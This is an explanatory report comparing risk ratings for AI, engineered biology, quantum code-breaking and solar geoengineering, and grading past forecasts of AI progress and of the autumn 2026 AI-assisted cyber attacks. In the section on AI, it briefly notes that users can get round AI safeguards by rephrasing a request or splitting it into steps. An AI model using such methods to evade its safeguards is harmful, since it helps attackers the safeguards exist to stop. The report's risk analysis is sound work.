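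The April 2024 report on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water, predicts that AI will spread broadly through society but will "very likely" still be narrow after ten years. Willis and colleagues describe narrow AI as producing results in a single area, such as classifying images. That description already fit chatbots poorly in 2024, and it fits even less well now that models write software, solve mathematical problems and summarise medical research. A ten-year rating that depends on such a category can quickly become outdated.

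Gerstein (2025), in *Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis*, reached a different result for the metaverse, a name for immersive online worlds, when examining how criminals could use it to target children. He expects the technology to become cheaper and more capable, with few legal obstacles, but calls the timing of its growth speculative because it depends largely on demand. This is a good reason to rate the factors separately, since an assessor who looked only at technical progress would expect the metaverse to spread much faster than it has.

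*Emerging Technology and Risk Analysis* (Gerstein, Espinosa and Leidy, 2024) applies the series' framework to pandemics caused by engineered viruses. The reports in the series define harm differently, so they can't show whether AI in a power station is more dangerous than an engineered virus.

Other parts of the US government have struggled to rate AI's risks. In December 2024, GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed 17 assessments of AI risk in critical infrastructure. All 17 identified uses of AI and 16 identified ways to reduce the risks, but none evaluated how large the risks were. Without that estimate, an agency can't tell which safeguards to fund first. Ten of the assessments also didn't match their safeguards to particular risks. The agencies had 90 days to finish, and the Department of Homeland Security's instructions hadn't fully covered how to evaluate risks or match safeguards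 to them.

### AI and engineering biology in the UK analysis

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* has separate entries for AI and engineering biology, and its format gives neither a score. Engineering biology is close to what others call synthetic biology. Its entry, "Impacts from the expansion of engineering biology", is under biosecurity, with antimicrobial resistance, foodborne disease and plant pests, while the AI entry is under technology and cyber security.

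These headings suggest different risks. The AI entry is about a technology advancing faster than its safety measures. The biology entry's title refers to expansion, so the concern is both what the technology can do and how widely people use it. A laboratory technique that hasn't improved in years can still become riskier if many more companies adopt it.

The two entries overlap because the government also links AI to biological attacks. An attacker who used AI to help design a virus would fit under both. The most serious biological emergencies are acute risks, which the government assesses elsewhere. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report, states that biological risks "regularly top the National Risk Register". Someone comparing only the two chronic entries would miss this and might conclude that the government worries about both technologies equally.

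Scientific reviews are also difficult to use for comparing risks. The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2025) covers ten fields, including AI, biotechnology, robotics and space, but doesn't score their risks. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and predicts that biotechnology will become a general-purpose technology because cells can manufacture whatever people learn to encode in DNA. NATO's *Science & Technology Trends 2025–2045* (2025) groups its findings into six broad trends, including a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology and a revolution in biotechnology. Pairing AI with quantum technology makes sense for a military alliance watching its rivals, but the two technologies have little in common as sources of accidents.

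### Four technologies side by side

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It is useful to compare because it resembles none of the other technologies. The table gives a judgement for each technology in late 2026.

| | AI | Engineered biology | Quantum code-breaking | Solar geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
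| Speed of improvement | Doubling in months on some tasks | Uneven | Fast in theory, slower in hardware | Hardly tested outdoors |
| Speed of onset | Hours to decades | Days to weeks | Days, and perhaps unnoticed | Months to years |
| Access | Anyone online | Trained people with a laboratory | A few rich states and companies | States or firms with fleets of aircraft |
| Reversibility | Low once copies are public | Very low once a virus spreads | None for messages already copied | Particles clear within a few years, but stopping suddenly is dangerous |
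| Safeguards | Improving but unreliable | Partial | Available but slow to install | Few agreed rules |

**AI.** The growth of METR's task time horizons is the fastest measured improvement among the four technologies. AI can cause harm within hours through a cyber attack, or over years if employers hire fewer people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that safeguards have improved, but users can still sometimes get round them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. It also notes that developers can't recall a model once they have published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers.

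The Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, warns that advances in engineering biology could make it much easier for hostile states and terrorists to create biological weapons. The skill and equipment required are still obstacles, but nobody could take back a contagious virus once it was spreading. Defences include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new diseases and developing vaccines. RAND has estimated what physical defences would protect Americans until drugs or vaccines were ready. It assumed a near-worst-case outbreak but an efficient government and a cooperative public, so the estimate covers whether the equipment would be adequate, not how people would behave.

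**Quantum code-breaking** is the only one of the four with a nearly complete technical fix. In 2024, the American standards agency NIST published encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. In its 2025 timetable, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre asks organisations to find their vulnerable systems by 2028, upgrade the most important by 2031 and finish by 2035.

*Low-Altitude High-Latitude Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Is Feasible With Existing Aircraft* (Duffey et al., 2025) models solar geoengineering with an annual release of 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide at a height of 13 km. In the model, this cooled the planet by about 0.6°C. Large modified jets could reach that height, so a country wouldn't have to design a new aircraft, but it would need a fleet and years of flights that others could easily see. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025)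 warns that a sudden stop could let temperatures rise by 1–2°C within a couple of decades if greenhouse gases were still high. The particles would be gone long before then. No treaty was written specifically to govern solar geoengineering.

None of the four technologies is worst on every criterion. AI leads on speed and access, and a contagious virus is the hardest to reverse. Almost no one has access to a quantum computer, but a spy agency may already be collecting encrypted messages to read once it has one. Adding up scores would hide these differences. The ranking also depends on who is using it. A health ministry should probably put engineered viruses first, while a diplomatic service whose secrets must keep for 30 years has good reason to start with encryption.

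### How close quantum code-breaking is

RSA-2048 is a widely used form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring a 2,048-bit number, about 617 digits long. The estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break it fell again in 2026.

| Estimate | Physical qubits needed |
|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Under 100,000 |

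Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) estimates that the calculation would take less than a week. The 2019 design would take eight hours, so the newer one uses fewer qubits partly by running more slowly. Both designs assume that each basic operation fails about once in a thousand tries.

*The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster and colleagues, 2026), from the company Iceberg Quantum, reduces the number again by using a more compact method of error correction. However, this method needs connections between distant qubits, which are hard to build in many kinds of quantum computer. Each of the three estimates describes a different machine, so they should not be treated as points on a smooth trend.

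Quantum hardware is still a long way behind. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits. In 2025, physicists at Caltech reported an array of 6,100 atoms that could serve as qubits, but holding atoms in place is much easier than running billions of reliable operations on them.

In June 2025 IBM set a target of building a quantum computer with 200 logical (error-corrected) qubits by 2029, and one with 2,000 logical qubits that could run a billion operations in 2033 or later. Gidney's method for breaking encryption needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion of the most demanding operations. The second machine would have enough qubits but would fall short on operations by a factor of at least six. Companies often miss such targets, but a better algorithm could also close the gap by needing fewer operations. A 2035 deadline for replacing encryption leaves little room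 for error in these estimates.

### When one technology speeds up another

A table with one row per technology treats each technology as if it developed alone. Suppose engineered biology would take ten years to reach some dangerous capability at its present pace. If AI doubles that pace after two years, the remaining eight years of work take four, and the capability arrives in year six. An assessor who extended the old trend in biology would predict the capability four years too late, even with a perfect forecast of AI.

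Code-breaking provides a real example. For six years, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored was 829 bits long. The record then fell twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September using the company's coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines.

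No quantum computer was involved, so someone tracking only qubits would have noticed nothing. The records don't put RSA-2048 in danger either. For the best conventional method, the work needed to factor a number *N* grows roughly in proportion to

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this rule, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number takes about 35 billion times as much. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. American standards ruled out those keys more than a decade ago, but old equipment may still use them. AI has brought forward the deadline for replacing the weakest encryption, but the deadline for replacing the strongest still depends mainly on progress in quantum computing.

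AI may also help to build quantum computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaQubit, for example, is a neural network that identifies errors in quantum calculations. But coding agents could also help organisations find and replace old encryption. AI could therefore shorten two of the times in Mosca's inequality, the wait for a code-breaking machine and the time needed to prepare for it, and nobody knows which will shrink more.

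In biology, AI could increase both the number of people able to cause harm and the harm an expert can cause. The Tony Blair Institute is also concerned about the second effect, and warns that AI tools for designing proteins could make engineered viruses deadlier or more contagious. Willis and colleagues point out that information alone isn't enough, because an attacker also has to make the weapon in a laboratory. This is a strong reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a bioweapons expert, but it is less reassuring about people who already have the training.

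Evidence since 2024 gives more reason for concern. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make such weapons. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported viable virus genomes written by AI. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the team had to build and test many designs to find ones that worked.

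RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. The exercises explored the possible consequences of a scenario that included the accidental release of an AI-generated virus that caused a pandemic. Because they assumed that the virus exists, they provide evidence about how prepared governments are but can't be used to estimate how likely such an event is.

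Separate rows can also lead to double counting. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic over ten years is 2% without AI and 3% with it. The pandemic row should be 3%. If the AI row includes the extra 1% as well as a 2% chance of unrelated AI disasters, it is also 3%, and someone who adds the rows gets 6% when the combined risk is closer to 5%. Assessors can avoid this by rating each risk twice, once with current AI and once with the AI they expect in a few years, and recording the difference separately. This takes more work, but it shows which ratings to revisit when a new model comes out.

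### Is AI like nuclear technology?

People often compare AI with nuclear technology because both have civilian and military uses, both have set off races between great powers, and some experts fear that either could cause a global catastrophe. The comparison is useful for thinking about arms races and accidents, but less useful for deciding how to control AI, because AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology.

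The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945. More than 80 years later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Treaties and security guarantees helped prevent that, as did the need for highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to make and which inspectors can count and weigh.

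AI has reached far more people in far less time than nuclear technology did. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release. The ability to build advanced models has spread more slowly than the ability to use them, but still faster than the ability to build nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on several tests and which anyone could download.

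Supporters of nuclear-style controls reply that the leading models do depend on something scarce. They need thousands of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, in data centres that are hard to hide. Governments could track those chips much as inspectors track uranium. This is the strongest part of the analogy, but it may weaken as training gets cheaper. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today and better methods halve the cost of matching it each year. After five years, matching it would cost about $31 million, which many organisations could afford. Uranium enrichment has also become cheaper, but much more slowly.

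Chip controls could delay the most capable models, even if they can't contain older ones forever. The delay would be useful if people spent it preparing defences. It would be much less useful if an older model were already dangerous, because nobody could gather up every copy. By contrast, South Africa was able to dismantle all six of the nuclear bombs it had built.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is also weak on deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI version of mutual assured destruction, in which countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side recognising an attack and knowing who launched it. A government would find it much harder to tell whether a rival's training run was about to produce a decisive advantage, so it might strike too late or attack a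 data centre doing harmless work.

Nuclear weapons are still the clearer danger in that their effects are well known, and a full-scale nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, starting within an hour of launch. An AI system has to act through something else, such as a computer network, a laboratory or a person it has persuaded. This gives defenders more places to intervene, but also many more to watch.

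Willis and colleagues think a badly designed AI system launching a nuclear weapon on its own is the least likely way for AI to cause a nuclear disaster. They are more concerned that a system could give a leader false warning of an attack, or that a government could trust AI's ability to find an enemy's missiles so much that it risks striking first. A firm rule that people must make launch decisions would address the danger of AI launching a weapon on its own, but it wouldn't stop a person from acting on bad information.

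## How well past ratings of speed and disruption have held up

Most forecasters in 2024 and 2025 underestimated how quickly AI would improve, but they were right that it wouldn't transform the economy immediately. An official British forecast from 2023 has also held up fairly well, partly because much of it was vague. By contrast, many assessors expected nanotechnology and self-driving cars to develop far faster than they did. Forecasts that extend a measured trend by about a year have the best record, while broad rankings of risks are almost impossible to check.

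### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months.

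| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
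| AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd made both test-score forecasts on a panel he joined in August 2025, and they were higher than most. He expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it came close to that score more than three years early. The forecast about famous mathematics problems came from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers and was wrong by almost three decades.

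Revenue is harder to count than test scores. Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that a widely quoted figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue had counted sales through partners in full. But even the lower figure of $50 billion, plus the roughly $65 billion that Todd gives for Anthropic in September, is well above the superforecasters' figure.

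Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how quickly low scores could rise. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecaster who adds two points every six months would expect 10% two years after the start, but a score that keeps doubling would reach 32%.

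These errors may all come from the same mistake. If the underlying pace of AI progress increases, nearly every forecast based on the old pace will be too low, no matter how many tests it covers.

Forecasts for a single year look much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the math test FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks. Their biggest miss was on the hacking test Cybench, where they underestimated progress by 20 percentage points. This is worrying for risk assessors because, of the abilities tested, hacking is the most directly connected to harm.

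That survey's median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, even though Todd was more optimistic than most of his panel. Forecasts seem to depend as much on who makes them as on how far ahead they look.

Some people expected AI to progress faster than it did. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, events that take a year in the scenario take 16 months in reality. Revenue was an exception, since the scenario predicted only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026.

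AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of the most prominent public predictions, had graded five predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses. One of the misses was the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, so the prediction came true at one leading company about a year late. The scorecard is a poor guide to forecasts in general because it covers prominent predictions, which tend to be bold.

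### Why benchmark results don't settle the economic date

Forecasters still expect the broadest economic changes to be decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the survey, AGI meant a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

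The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who gave the experts' median answer to both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

These dates may well be too late, but the fact that forecasters have badly underestimated test scores doesn't establish that, because the date of the milestone depends on the slowest occupation. Suppose AI overtakes professionals in 90 out of 100 occupations by 2032 but takes until 2050 to overtake them in the last one. Even if it overtook them in the first 90 twice as fast, the milestone would still arrive in 2050.

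Slow adoption can also delay the economic effects of a capable model. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Forecasters can therefore greatly underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will improve and still be right about its economic effects.

The errors on benchmarks are still a reason to trust the long-range dates less. The panel's median expert expected AI models to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR, whose measure the question used, reported a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

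Forecasters also change their predicted dates for AGI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* shows that Todd was the only forecaster it tracked who moved his date earlier during 2025, but between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. A government that planned around these dates would have had to revise its plan twice in two years.

### The UK's 2023 forecast, claim by claim

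The UK government's 2023 paper *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is easier to check because its forecasts cover a fixed period of about 18 months and it has a scale that converts words such as "unlikely" into percentages.

| Claim | Probability given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI development slows down | 25–35% | It didn't |
| Larger, better language models come out | 95–100% | They did |
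| Open models overtake the best commercial ones | 10–20% | They came close but didn't |
| AI fully automates hacking | 25–35% | It didn't |
| AI speeds up work in fields such as biotechnology | 40–50% | It did in places, such as designing virus genomes |
| AI amplifies existing risks more than it creates new ones | "More likely" | Broadly right |
| AI sharply increases the speed and scale of some threats | None | Right, but the clearest evidence came in 2026 |
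| Fake media could make up much of what is online by 2026 | None | "Could" makes this impossible to score |

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to an event, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The first four claims in the table score about 0.05 if we use the middle of each range.

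That is a good result, but four claims are very few. Three of them were only predictions that something big was unlikely to happen within about two years, and such predictions are usually right.

Other claims are too vague to score. The government thought political risks would become as significant as digital ones by 2025, but didn't explain how to compare the two. The government was also almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, which is a sensible warning but hard to prove wrong.

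The claim about speed and scale seems right in direction, though its timing is uncertain. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes nearly the same judgement three years later. It rates AI as highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups but unlikely to change their basic goals.

The government cautiously predicted that obstacles to developing weapons, such as obtaining materials and laboratory skill, would persist, but noted that they were already falling and that AI could speed this up. Experts who gave a date did worse. Most expected AI to take until 2030 to cross an important threshold for biological risk, but a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute found that it had done so in early 2025. The government's vaguer claim was harder to get wrong, but would also have been less useful to someone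 deciding when to strengthen defences.

### The cyber attacks of autumn 2026

The World Economic Forum's survey of late 2025 ranked AI 30th out of 33 risks by severity over the two years to 2028. About a year later, several governments reported a surge in cyber attacks, many of them involving AI.

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive warned that Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks. AI was helping people find software flaws at a much higher rate, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Even a specialist agency seems to have taken about two months to recognise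 the change.

The numbers are clearer in Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day in October, up from 10 a day in September and between 3 and 4 a day in the previous fiscal year.

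AI's share of the Japanese surge is uncertain. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. But the security news site ScanNetSecurity (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office has said only that attackers may have used AI to research targets and break in. The regulator also counts reports, not attacks, so some of the October cases may have begun earlier.

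The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the bureau's description of the change, but ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI gave no count of incidents.

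Some of the intervals were short. ARTEX, the tool in that headline, is an open-source program for testing an organisation's security. It was released in July 2026 and attackers were misusing it by August, but the FBI didn't issue its first alert until 13 November. ARTEX had disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, yet a later count found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels on the internet, 90% of which had first appeared after that date. Some belonged to researchers, but removing the original didn't stop the program from spreading.

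The attacks don't prove that the survey's respondents were wrong. They were rating severity for the whole world over a period that runs until 2028. Many of them may also have counted AI-assisted attacks under cyber insecurity, which came 6th.

The NCSC's analysis supports putting these attacks under cyber insecurity. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools gave attackers no abilities they would normally lack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

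Cheaper attacks can do a lot of damage even without any new technique. Suppose a gang can afford to probe 1,000 companies, and 1% of them have left a password exposed, so the gang gets into ten. If AI cuts the cost of each attempt by 90%, the same budget covers 10,000 companies and yields 100 break-ins.

The agency's view may also be changing. In December it published a blog post called *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026). Anyone who had put off preparing for AI until 2028 because it ranked 30th would already have been caught unprepared, and would have done better to look at the cyber ranking.

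### Technologies that moved more slowly than expected

Around 2000, some technologists feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, would produce machines that copied themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering examined the field in 2004 and found no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned about the health effects of loose nanoparticles.

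Nobody has built the machines. Nanotechnology instead spread through ordinary products such as sunscreen, computer chips and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Concern about slower harm to health has lasted longer. A 2013 European Environment Agency volume on early warnings included nanotechnology among its cases (IISD, 2013). In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because regulators couldn't rule out that its particles damage DNA. An assessor who gave nanotechnology a single rating in 2000 would have combined a sudden catastrophe that has not happened with a slow health risk that deserved study.

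Forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong mainly about timing. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but took until 2025 to reach 250,000 paid rides a week across a few cities.

A car that drives well almost all the time is still too dangerous to sell, and rare failures take a long time to measure. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a company's cars were exactly that dangerous, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be

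e^(−1.2n ÷ 100,000,000)

That chance falls below 5% only after about 250 million miles. A company would therefore need that many miles without a death to be reasonably confident that its cars were safer than human drivers.

This suggests that ratings of any technology should consider how much failure its users can tolerate. Criminals can tolerate far more than hospitals and airlines can. A hacking tool that fails on 99 companies out of 100 is still worth running if each attempt costs little, so the need for high reliability won't delay misuse the way it delays adoption by hospitals and airlines.

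Old watch lists overrated some risks and underrated others. Swiss Re's 2019 SONAR report listed the spread of 5G mobile networks among its top emerging risks, partly because people might claim that the radiation had harmed their health. Such claims have not followed in large numbers. The report's choice of another top risk, the clash between digital technology and old hardware, looks better justified now that attackers can easily search for neglected systems.

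The 2019 report also warned that governments and central banks had little room to respond to a crisis. When COVID-19 arrived the next year, they spent and lent enormous amounts, although high inflation followed. The report's headline risks did not include a pandemic, partly because life insurers already treated pandemics as a familiar risk. A list of emerging risks can therefore omit the next disaster because it isn't new. One edition is too small a sample to judge SONAR, and nobody can calculate its accuracy because it gave no probabilities.

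### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution often argue that governments regulate many dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from published work and interviews and checked each one against scientific reviews.

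To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have shown with at least "high confidence" (67–95%) that the risk wasn't real. Only four cases qualified:

- a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in the US in case a crop disease returned;
- the 1976 American vaccination campaign against swine flu;
- a 1977 rule requiring warning labels on the sweetener saccharin;
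- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, such as acid rain, and the science on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that led to no regulation, or cases where critics had looked at only part of the risk.

Swine flu is the most relevant case for judging speed. A new strain infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey, killing one of them. Officials knew of no new flu strain that had appeared without causing a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of danger, but others thought distributing it would then take too long. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some died as a result, and the epidemic never came. Officials had rightly compared the risk's speed with their response time, but they misjudged the virus.

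Four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms. Most of the cases came from a few books and articles whose authors were looking for examples of excessive regulation, so this is not the rate of false alarms among warnings in general. That search should have made false alarms easier to find, so it is striking that so few qualified.

The definition, however, lowers the count of false alarms, because it excludes unsettled cases that may later prove false. If a third of the 88 cases were real, or about 29, the four false alarms make up 12% of the 33 clear cases. If every unsettled case also proved false, the share would be 53%. Hansen and Tickner are right that false alarms are less common than critics claim, but their data don't establish how much less common.

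They also exclude alarms that regulators ignored. That suits a study of regulation but not a study of risk ratings, because a mistaken rating can do harm without leading to a law. For example, no government restricted the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in response to the false claim that it causes autism, but fewer British parents had their children vaccinated.

### Which judgements hold up best

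Extending a trend works best with several years of measurements and a forecast of only the next one or two years. The one-year AI forecasts and Farmer and Lafond's work on technology costs both support this. The method fails when the trend changes, as it did for AI in 2024, and it can't show how much harm a given test score implies. It also depends on measuring the right thing. Extending the progress of self-driving demonstrations would have missed the rare failures that delayed the cars.

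Expert panels are more useful for questions with no trend to extend, such as how likely AI is to help someone make a weapon. On AI, they have usually predicted the right direction of change but expected it to come later than it did. Superforecasters may have done worst because they tend to start from how often similar things happened in the past. That habit helps when people overreact to news but hurts when a technology is accelerating. Correcting every panel's dates by the same amount would be a mistake, since the panels were right about GDP and jobs.

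Broad rankings are the weakest guide to timing because nobody can check them against events. Organisers could easily fix this by also asking for the probability of a few specific events by a set date, such as a cyber attack cutting off power to a million people before 2029.

The NCSC's new assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, makes projections to 2028, the year the World Economic Forum's two-year outlook ends. Researchers will then be able to compare how much warning each one gave, which can help improve official forecasts.
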